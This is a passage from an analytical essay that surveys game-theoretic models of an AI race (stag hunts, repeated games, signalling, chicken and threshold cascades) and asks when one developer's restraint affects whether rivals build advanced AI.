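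### Whether the prize and the danger rise together

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that advocates of racing can't assume a large prize without also accepting a large danger. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival, then examine what else those assumptions imply.

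A project to build an AI that could defeat a nuclear power would threaten that country's survival even before the AI was finished, giving the country reason to attack the project. The AI would also have to improve very fast, or other states would keep up or intervene. But faster improvement would leave its makers less time to develop ways of controlling it, and losing control would be worse the more powerful it was. Even if they kept control, the few people who commanded it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

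Katzke and Futerman conclude that the choice whether to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches this description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these numbers, holding back has the higher expected payoff for a side that thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above about 11%.

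They infer that inspections of a treaty could be "far from perfect", because the required confidence falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to a race. But it doesn't always fall. When we raised the penalty for losing from 1 to 9 in the simple model, a race became worse by 3.2, yet the required confidence rose from 44% to 80%. The required confidence depends on how much we lose by building when the rival holds back, compared with how much we lose by holding back when the rival builds. A greater danger of catastrophe raises the first loss, and a greater fear of defeat raises the second.

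The blogger Scott Alexander had also linked the prize and the danger in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. The people who first developed electricity, cars and computers got rich, but the balance of power hardly changed, and all developed countries now have these technologies. A six-month lead in AI would be decisive only if AI could improve itself so quickly that the leader pulled far ahead of its rivals overnight. Alexander thinks nobody could correct the flaws of an AI that changed so much in that time. Anyone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology should therefore worry less about losing the race, while those who expect it to transform the world overnight should worry more about control.

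This is a good objection to anyone who assumes a decisive victory and a negligible risk without explaining how both could be true. It doesn't prove that the game is a stag hunt, because a larger prize also raises the risk worth accepting. If a catastrophe has a value of -9 and the value of winning rises from 1 to 4, the highest chance of catastrophe worth accepting rises from 10% to about 31%, so the actual chance would have to rise too for the game to be a stag hunt.

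Aschenbrenner proposes keeping the prize while reducing the danger by spending part of a secure lead on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the plan depends on China not starting a war to prevent an American victory, and on the United States treating safety as an important goal. They see little sign of concern for safety in the Trump administration.

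### What holding back would lead to

The models also differ in what happens if both sides hold back. In the simple model, nobody gets advanced AI. In the RAND model, one country still gets AGI for certain, but more safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls its safer option a moratorium, but a country that pauses can still win in its model.

In the model, two states each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth some negative multiple of that. A safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything and more if the loser shares the benefits. Racing makes a state more likely to finish first, but a win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a win by a pausing state carries none. When both make the same choice, the frontrunner is more likely to win than the laggard.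 Technological uncertainty reduces the effect of both a lead and racing on who wins.

Roussel and colleagues divide the results into four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, the expected harm of a catastrophe is so great that both states pause.
- In Trust, the game is a stag hunt.
- In Preemption, racing is the only equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

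For two equally capable states, the formulas give these boundaries, with the harm from a catastrophe expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| Winner's share of the advantage | Uncertainty | Preemption if a catastrophe costs less than | Safe Harmony if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| All | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The states are in Trust between the two boundaries. More uncertainty and a smaller advantage for the winner each make restraint easier, because they reduce what a state gains by racing.

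The first boundary in the top row is low partly because a state gives up little by pausing. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, but if both pause, each still wins half the time, and safely, so mutual pausing is worth 0.5 to each. A moratorium that actually stopped development would have no winner, so that 0.5 would have to come from the value of keeping the present balance of power. A state that valued this at only 0.3 would keep to the moratorium only if a catastrophe were more than about 3.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, twice the original figure.

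Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast of human extinction is often around 5%, but among more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These forecasts are about advanced AI in general, whereas the model's figure should measure only how much more dangerous racing is than pausing. If some of the danger would remain after a pause, 15% is too high for the difference even if it is right for the total. With 5%, the boundary in the top row moves from 1.6 to 2.9. It would move further without the model's assumption that a less dangerous race also gives a state less extra speed.

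### When the rival builds anyway

If we are certain that the rival will build, none of this gives us a reason to hold back unless holding back is the better response. It is never the better response in the simple model, the RAND model or the trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which even a 20% chance that a rival will build superintelligence is enough to make a state build it first. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build, ending in either a loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build and accept the 10% risk, though the rest of humanity might strongly prefer that it stop. To stop, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would not build.

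If a rival is certain to build, our choice depends on how much danger we add by joining in. The simple model assumes that we add none. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 20% with one builder and higher with two. With the original payoffs, holding back against a rival who builds gives us −2.6, and joining in is worse if it raises the chance of catastrophe above about 29%. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did, and the dominance argument would support restraint. But if we thought defeat as bad as the catastrophe, no increase in danger would make holding back better, because a rival's safe victory would also be the worst result for us.

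There are reasons to think a second builder adds danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would draw money and people away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. None of them estimates the size of the increase, so we can't tell from the models whether it would pass a threshold like 29%.

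Roussel and colleagues are the exception among these modellers. In Safe Harmony, a state should pause even if its rival races, because it still has a chance of winning safely, which also makes the reckless side less likely to win. The pausing state's chance of winning safely is only 18% between equally capable states in the top row, but it would be zero if the state stopped work completely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank holding back alone last, but they note that the ranking could change if human extinction is much worse than domination by an adversary.

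### What leaders believe about the danger

The payoffs in all these models are assumptions, and a government will act on its own estimates of them. Suppose we put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the rival's leaders put it at 5%. With the payoffs in the simple model, we are in a stag hunt, but they think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where building is better for them whatever we do. If we know this, we should expect them to build, and our best reply is to build too. One sceptical government is enough to start the race, even if it is wrong about the danger. A conditional commitment from us wouldn't help, because the sceptics would rather build alone than have both sides hold back.

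Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while nobody has concrete experience of it. They also consider leaders who believe in the danger but accept it, quoting a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The three invoke the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in a future AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the simple model, leaders who think defeat is as bad as catastrophe are still in a stag hunt when the risk is 20%. They would hold back if they were more than 80% sure that their rival would too, but few governments are likely to be that sure of an adversary.

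Roussel and colleagues argue that belief in the danger is spreading. They cite warnings from leading researchers, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This is evidence that many people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that governments consider a catastrophe so much worse than losing to a rival that they would stop. The paper also cites President Joe Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

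Each government would also have to know that the other shared its fear. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same information and assess the danger in the same way. They expect the incentives to favour acceleration until the risks are common knowledge. A government that feared a catastrophe but thought its rival didn't would still have reason to build.

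## Models in which two rivals watch and answer each other

A self-interested rival may still build even if it sees us hold back. The racing advocates' payoff table is a prisoner's dilemma, so building is better for the rival whatever it sees us do. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, accepts that defecting is the only rational response when two sides play such a game once.

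This is a problem for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that a country's opponents become "substantially less likely to race" if it refrains. The rival's choice depends on ours only under some further condition, such as that the game is really a stag hunt, that the two sides face the same choice repeatedly, or that our conduct reveals something about us that the rival didn't know. They rely most on beliefs, and are more confident that racing changes what opponents think their incentives are than that it changes the incentives themselves.

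### When the rival moves second

In the stag hunt described earlier, each side gets 0 if neither builds, −1 if it builds alone, −2.6 if it holds back alone and −1.8 if both build. When neither side can see the other's choice, each does better by holding back only if it is at least about 44% sure that its rival will hold back too.

Suppose we move first and the rival sees what we do. If we hold back, it gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building, so it holds back. If we build, it gets −2.6 by holding back and −1.8 by building, so it builds. Since it is in the rival's interest to copy us, we get 0 if we hold back and −1.8 if we build.

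The rival may not have these payoffs, since its leaders might think the danger is small and build no matter what we do. Let *q* be the chance that the rival would hold back if we did. Holding back then has an expected payoff of −2.6(1 − *q*), while building gives −1.8 for certain, because either kind of rival will build if we do. Holding back is better when *q* is above about 31%. Moving first in public means we can be less confident that the rival will hold back and still do better by holding back ourselves, because we can no longer hope to build alone.

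The rival might also misread what we do. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a stag hunt in which the second player sometimes mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one, and finds that taking turns helps peace only if such mistakes are rare enough. With the payoffs above, a 10% chance of being misread raises the confidence we need from 31% to 34%, and a 20% chance raises it to 38%. Once the chance reaches almost one in three, moving first has no advantage over choosing at the same time.

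If both sides choose at once, mutual building is always an equilibrium. Taking turns also helps by removing that equilibrium when mistakes are rare and trust is high enough. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sequential game, a first player who holds back can then expect a willing rival to do the same.

All this assumes that we can't resume in secret, but a laboratory could announce a pause in March and restart in June without telling anyone. A rival that knew we were in a stag hunt wouldn't worry, because restarting would take us from 0 to −1. But a rival that suspected we preferred to build alone would have to guess whether we had restarted, and would again need to be 44% sure of us. A pause that outsiders can inspect, or that takes a long time to reverse, is therefore better evidence than an announcement.

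Jervis adds that a state can safely wait and see only if it would survive being cheated. Opponents of a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". A government that thinks the same about coming second in AI will not wait for its rival to move first, even if it would prefer that neither side built it.

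### When the choice comes up again

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, rivals can sustain restraint if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose two rivals decide every few months whether to build, then see what the other did and receive the payoffs in the racing advocates' table. The payoff is 4 for building alone (*T*), 3 for mutual restraint (*R*) and 2 for a race (*P*).

Let *δ* be the weight that a side gives to the next period compared with the present one. It is lower if the side is impatient or thinks the competition may end soon. Each side holds back as long as the other does, and builds forever after if the other cheats. The total payoffs are:

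- for holding back, *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*)
- for cheating, *T* + *δP* + *δ*²*P* + … = *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating when *δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2. A side that cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later period, so it has no reason to cheat if it cares at least half as much about the next period as about this one.

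The threshold depends on the size of the payoffs. It falls to a third if a race is worth 1 instead of 2, and rises to three quarters if mutual restraint is worth 2.5 instead of 3. People who expect a race to be very dangerous can therefore expect restraint to survive among less patient rivals.

The competition must also have no known last period. If both sides knew which period was the last, they would build in it, because nobody could punish them afterwards. Knowing this, they would have nothing to lose by building in the period before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier period. Two governments would have this problem if they agreed on exactly when AGI would arrive.

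Cheating is more attractive if it goes unseen. A side that can build secretly for *k* periods gets a payoff of 4 in each of them before the race begins, so mutual restraint lasts only if *δ* to the power *k* is at least one half.

| Weight on the next period | Longest time that cheating can go unseen |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 period |
| 0.8 | 3 periods |
| 0.9 | 6 periods |
| 0.95 | 13 periods |
| 0.99 | 68 periods |

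For example, at a weight of 0.9, rivals can sustain restraint with a delay of six periods (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

This calculation understates the gain from cheating, because it gives a cheat only the ordinary race payoff after discovery. A laboratory that had built in secret for a year would start the race ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this in a model of two AI firms that continuously adjust their speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible whenever the more advanced firm is above a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. The firms can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

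In one of their examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. When both firms race at top speed, a firm's own progress adds 2 to its profit growth rate and its rival's progress subtracts 1. Profits grow at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both slow to half speed, so the firms prefer slowing together if racing brings disaster at a rate above 0.5. But a firm whose rival is certain to race loses 1 in growth by slowing, so it slows only if the disaster rate is above 1.

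Between these two rates, a firm's best choice depends on how its rival responds. At a disaster rate of 0.9, pacing together from an equal start on the safety threshold is worth 0.40 to each firm, and racing is worth 0.345. A leader that slows temporarily while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340. The leader can therefore be right to race against that rival, even though both would be better off pacing together.

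Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms can hide new models until they deploy them. Pacing can't last below the lower rate, however short the delay, but it can last above the higher rate, however long the delay. Between the two rates, pacing can last only if the delay is no longer than a maximum, which grows with the danger. If the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the maximum under their formula is about seven times as long at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.6.

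Joint racing is also an equilibrium in this middle range, however quickly the firms detect cheating. Self-interested rivals can sustain restraint when they interact repeatedly, but they may still race because each expects the other to.

### When one win ends the game

The threat to race once cheating is discovered does not deter a side that expects to have won by then. Suppose a side that builds secretly for long enough gains permanent control, and so receives 4 in every later period instead of 2. It then receives 4 in every period if it cheats and 3 if both sides keep to restraint, so restraint is never better for it, however patient it is.

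Only the risk of being discovered before winning can deter this kind of cheat. Let *c* be the chance that the other side finds out in time and joins the race. Cheating is then worth 2*c* + 4(1 − *c*), which is no more than 3 when *c* is at least one half. The threshold is again (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), but here it is the minimum chance of catching the cheat in time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. The payoffs are 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, 2.5 for cooperation and 1 for a race, so the chance of timely discovery has to be about 32% to deter a breakout. The time available for discovery depends on how far one country is behind the other. In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

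That window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep accumulating computing power. After two years the follower could catch up in 5.7 months, so inspectors would have to work much faster to be as likely to catch it. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the agreement remains worthwhile to both countries for about 19 months. Halving that cost extends this to about 32 months.

Gan had no evidence for the national payoffs, so these dates only illustrate the mechanism. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first. The follower would therefore have to use its temporary lead before the leader reaches that stage.

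A 32% chance of discovery also means that an attempted breakout would succeed 68% of the time. The threat deters a rival with the assumed payoffs because the attempt isn't worth the risk. A government that feared it had misjudged those payoffs might demand a much higher chance of discovery.

Jervis, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, suggests dividing a large exchange into many small ones. Each side can then check what the other did before taking the next step, and neither loses much from one betrayal. In the same way, developers could agree to pause at successive levels of capability and compare findings. This would restore the threat of future punishment, but only as long as no single step was big enough to decide the contest.

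### Showing that we would hold back

Our conduct can also change the rival's choice by changing what it believes about us. Suppose there are two kinds of developer. Willing developers are in a stag hunt and will hold back if they trust the other side, whereas racers always want to build. The rival thinks there is a 40% chance that we are willing, just short of the 44% it needs to hold back.

Suppose we now make a sacrifice, such as delaying a finished model or opening our data centres to foreign inspectors, and that willing developers do this 80% of the time and racers 20% of the time. The chance that we are willing and make the sacrifice is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. The chance that we are racers and make it is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. After seeing the sacrifice, the rival should put the chance that we are willing at 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%, which is enough for it to hold back.

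If the rival sees that we could have taken the step and didn't, its confidence should fall to about 14%. If racers took the step as often as willing developers, the rival would learn nothing from it and its estimate would stay at 40%. A public promise is weak evidence for this reason, since a racer can make one while giving up almost nothing. The step also has less effect on a very distrustful rival. One that began at 10% would reach only 31%, and we would have to do something more revealing before it held back.

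Racers take the step less often because they would have to give up something that willing developers don't want. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this difference, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes and tests it. In the theory, two players meet twice, usually with less at stake the first time. Being exploited hurts willing and hostile players equally, but only a hostile player would gain by exploiting the other. At some first-round stakes, a willing player will therefore still cooperate, while a hostile player will exploit the other immediately.

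If too little is at stake in the first round, hostile players will cooperate to win trust so they can cheat later, but if too much is at stake, willing players won't take the risk. In Yoder and Haynes's version, the payoffs determine the range of first-round stakes in which only willing players cooperate.

| Initial chance that the other side is willing | Lowest first-round stakes, as a share of the second round's | Highest |
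|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Kydd concluded that states that want only security can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The table supports this in principle, since some range always works. But at 5% trust the range is so narrow that two governments would need to know each other's payoffs almost exactly to find it. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test, low initial trust made cooperation rarer.

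A state can also signal restraint while it continues to build AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and wants to convince another state that it won't abuse that advantage. If the signal fails, the other state may start a war to prevent the first from gaining it. Such reassurance could prevent an attack without giving either side a reason to stop developing AI.

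Building also sends a signal. Suppose half of willing developers build out of fear, while all racers build. A rival that was 40% sure we were willing would be only 25% sure after seeing us build. It would then have more reason to build too, and if it did, we would trust it less. Jervis calls this kind of escalation a spiral and traces it to the security dilemma, in which the things a state does to protect itself make others less secure.

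The spiral is worse if the rival doesn't realise that a developer willing to hold back may still build out of fear. It will take our building as proof that we are racers, and its confidence that we would hold back will fall to zero. Jervis found this attitude in a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing "when no man pursueth". His remark didn't allow for the possibility that an innocent government might be afraid.

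In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that an American project to gain a decisive advantage might start the race with China that it was supposed to win. Its supporters would then see the race as confirming their belief that China would have raced anyway.

Spirals do not always last. In a repeated version of their model, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that two peaceful sides eventually learn to trust each other if each knows how the other has read its moves. If those readings are private, a side that faces a hostile move can't tell whether its rival is an aggressor or is responding to a misreading of that side's last move, and conflict can become permanent. This gives AI developers a reason to share inspection findings.

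But a government can also be too ready to explain a rival's build-up as fear. Jervis writes that the British were disposed to see Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about the causes of the First World War. Reassurance would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but in this case reassurance "helped destroy Europe". In the model, no signal from us can make a racer willing to hold back.

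### When restraint invites the rival to build

In the models so far, one side's restraint has either made restraint more attractive to the other side or had no effect. Economists call choices strategic complements when one side's restraint encourages the other's, and strategic substitutes when it makes the other more eager to build. With substitutes, a rival may do the reverse of what we do.

Jervis shows how this can happen when a race is the worst outcome for everyone. Suppose we change the payoff for a race in the racing advocates' table to −1 and leave the other payoffs the same. If we build, the rival now does better to hold back, getting 0 instead of −1. If we hold back, it does better to build, getting 4 instead of 3. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it won't give way.

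Greater fear of a race can therefore make restraint less likely to spread. In chicken, a country that commits itself to building first gets a payoff of 4, as long as its rival notices and isn't trying to do the same. If both commit, both get their worst outcome. Chicken also applies only if the danger comes mainly from having two builders. If a lone builder were just as likely to cause a catastrophe, building alone would no longer be worth 4.

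When we stop, the chance to catch up may give a rival that is behind another reason to build. Fudenberg and Koh cite older studies of research races in which laggards become discouraged. If a large lead would make a rival give up, a pause by the leader may bring that rival back into the race.

Roussel and colleagues call a related case "Subversion". The frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Suppose the winner takes everything, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both moved at the same pace. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues compare, their formulas give these expected payoffs, with the frontrunner's first.

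| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Frontrunner races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing. But the laggard also does better to race if the frontrunner races. The pause improves the laggard's chance without changing its decision, so the laggard in this model is a fixed rival, not one that reverses. The frontrunner still does better to pause, because it would win safely 62% of the time and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 15% to about 6%. This result depends on the model's assumption that a country can pause and still win.

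A rival that keeps building after we slow down may still be willing to stop later. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up with the leader, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. In the first months, the leader's restraint would seem to have failed. The leader also has to give up its lead, so a government cannot have both restraint and permanent superiority this way.

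The leader can also affect how fast a follower moves, even if it doesn't affect the follower's decision. In Gan's main scenario, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so closing a six-month gap takes 12 months. The leader could keep its lead while moving at a small fraction of full speed, because the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full pace at the same capability and date.

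Gan inferred the 81% from assumptions about the size of the lead and the time needed to catch up. In a simpler version of the calculation, which assumes that catching up takes 12 months, the share is 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. At any of these values, a rival determined to build no matter what we did would still build more slowly if we stopped.

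## Models with many developers

People who call advanced AI inevitable often have no particular rival in mind. When Altman told Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, his claim covered every potential developer. Google could have given up without proving him wrong, because another developer might have gone ahead instead. This version of the argument depends on how one developer's restraint affects the chance that anyone builds advanced AI.

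### The chance that someone builds

Suppose we have five rivals who decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of building if we build and a 50% chance if we hold back. The chance that none of them builds is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, if we build and 0.5⁵, or about 3%, if we hold back. Holding back lowers each rival's chance of building by 40 percentage points, but the chance that at least one builds falls only from nearly 100% to about 97%.

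If either all five build or none does, that chance falls from 90% to 50%, the same as with a single rival. Our influence on whether anyone builds therefore depends on how strongly each rival responds to us and on how the rivals' choices are linked.

We can reuse the racing advocates' payoff table if "rival builds" now means that at least one rival builds. Each rival starts with a 90% chance of building, and the last column below shows how low our restraint would have to push that chance for holding back to score higher.

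| Independent rivals | Chance that at least one builds if each has a 50% chance | Holding back is better if each rival's chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 18% |
| 3 | 88% | 13% |
| 5 | 97% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 4% |

A link between the rivals helps only if our restraint can influence them through it. The link makes no difference if they move together only because of a common cause, such as the price of chips.

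Someone may build advanced AI even if every developer wants what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several altruistic agents can each take some step alone, and each relies on its own judgment, the step happens more often than it should. Suppose building would be a mistake and each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one builds is then 67%. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity to discourage agents from acting alone.

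*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* replies that altruistic agents who thought carefully would already act less often. Unless all the others hold back, one developer's choice doesn't change whether advanced AI gets built. If they hold back because they think building it would do harm, their restraint is evidence that it would. But this argument works only among developers with similar aims, because one that mainly wants to beat its competitors will treat their restraint as an opportunity.

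### How a norm could link rivals

A norm of restraint would link developers' choices if each developer that held back gave the others more reason to do the same. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models this kind of process with a crowd that might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person does. At that number, the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs for that person, so people with different motives can have the same threshold.

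Suppose each of five firms will stop building once a certain number of others have stopped, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The firm with threshold 0 stops on its own, which is enough for the firm with threshold 1, and so on until all five have stopped. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first firm would still stop, but the other four would keep building because each needs at least two others to stop first.

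In Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, and the same small change reduces the riot from 100 people to one. Newspapers would report the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, although the crowds are almost identical. Observers could misjudge AI firms in the same way. The four firms in this example that carry on after a competitor stops would each hold back if enough others did, but they look as if they would continue regardless.

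The outcome is also hard to predict from the firms' average willingness. If each firm's threshold were equally likely to be any number from 0 to 4, all five would end up holding back about 41% of the time, and none would about 33% of the time. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes such cascades less sensitive to small changes in the group. A firm that happens to hold back slightly before its threshold is reached can fill a gap that would otherwise have stopped the cascade.

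A prominent firm's example may also fill the gap. In Granovetter's model, people can give more weight to friends than to strangers, and AI firms might likewise give more weight to the industry leader. If the firm with threshold 0 is the leader and the others count its restraint twice, both firms with threshold 2 will follow it, and then the other two will follow.

The firms could also stop together. Even with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, joint restraint is stable because each firm sees four others holding back. Conditional commitments that take effect simultaneously can therefore work even when one firm's example would not.

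But a norm can't stop a firm that would build regardless. If the other four have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, they all hold back, but that firm still builds. One firm's decision to resume building can also lead others to resume. Suppose all five firms in the original example have stopped and the one with threshold 1 starts building again. The firm with threshold 4 now sees only three others holding back, so it resumes, and the firms with thresholds 3 and 2 follow in turn.

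### When rivals can replace us

A developer that withdraws may also strengthen its competitors. Its researchers will look for other jobs, its investors will have money to invest elsewhere, and its customers will still want a product. If all of these go to rivals, the total amount of development may stay the same, with rivals doing the share that the developer gave up.

This is the problem of replaceability, which people have mostly discussed in relation to careers. Todd (2012) argues in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that it is too simple to compare a worker with whoever would otherwise have had the job. The replacement usually leaves another job, which someone else then fills, so the full effect depends on a chain of moves. If a researcher leaves one AI laboratory and the laboratory hires a replacement from another, AI development has still lost a researcher unless someone further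 along the chain enters the field.

*‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, advises readers to be suspicious when someone uses replaceability to show that a choice has little effect, because the claim needs detailed analysis. It suggests asking a potential employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. For an AI company, the equivalent is asking where its staff, money and customers would go if it held back. The answer also depends on how it holds back, since a company that closes frees up all its resources, while one that slows down can keep its researchers and chips and use them for safety work or existing products.

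The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examines replaceability as a moral excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*. He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research but points out, correctly, that someone else would take the job. If this is a good excuse, it seems to excuse a hired killer too.

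Glover nevertheless rejects several familiar replies. One is to ask what would happen if everyone acted this way. Asking this doesn't change the answer if our description of the act includes the fact that a replacement is waiting. But if we leave out what others will do, we can reach disastrous conclusions. A country in a nuclear standoff might conclude that it should disarm, and then be destroyed because no other country did.

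Glover also does not accept that we should refuse simply to avoid being the one who does the harm. He compares this attitude to a story in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is using an onion to pull an old woman out of a lake of fire when other sinners grab on. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

Glover finds more promise in the side effects of refusing. The scientist could do useful research instead, while whoever takes the weapons job might not have done anything useful otherwise. Someone who refuses can also campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite, and such acts "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Sometimes each refusal makes the next more likely, which Glover calls a spiral. Granovetter's cascade is one example. Glover thinks an obscure scientist with a family to support and no other job prospects might have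 too little influence for these effects to matter, and in that case he accepts the excuse. But he adds that people would notice if someone like Bertrand Russell refused. People would probably also notice if a leading AI company refused.

The excuse that rivals will build advanced AI anyway may work for each developer but fail for all of them together. *What We Together Do*, a draft paper by Parfit (1988), treats other people's acts as part of the circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when we ask what we should do. Each of five laboratories can be right that the other four would build it anyway, even though the five could prevent this by agreeing to stop. A government with authority over all five can't use the excuse either.

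In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) considers how people who judge acts by their consequences can condemn an act that seems to make no difference. Kagan's answer is to count the chance that the act will tip the outcome. With the five independent rivals above, there is about a 3% chance that all five also hold back, which would make our restraint decisive. But we also have to count the other 97% of cases, where at least one rival builds. With the racing advocates' payoffs, holding back scores 0.03 × 3, or about 0.09, and building scores about 2.

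### Whether, when, how many and how carefully

Glover's distinction between two kinds of threshold helps show what a single developer can still influence. In an election, a vote that doesn't tip the result has no effect on who wins. But when someone runs a heater during a power shortage, everyone's blackout may last a hundredth of a second longer. Nobody would notice the difference, yet each additional heater prolongs the blackout.

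Glover argues that such small harms count, using the example of 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice losing a single bean, but they all lose their lunch, so Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

Whether anyone ever builds advanced AI is like the election, because one builder is enough. When it is built, how many developers build it and how carefully they do so are more like the blackout, so a developer may have a real effect on them even with almost no influence on whether anyone builds it.

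*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustration in which three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on this research. They then take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way.

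The table shows what happens if one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all three jointly. Gan's formulas also give the 20-month figure and the result for rivals that ignore the slowdown.

| | Rivals' computing power spent on research | Months until rivals finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One slows, rivals ignore it | 50% | 18 | 61% |
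| One slows, rivals respond | 35% | 20 | 57% |
| All three slow | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

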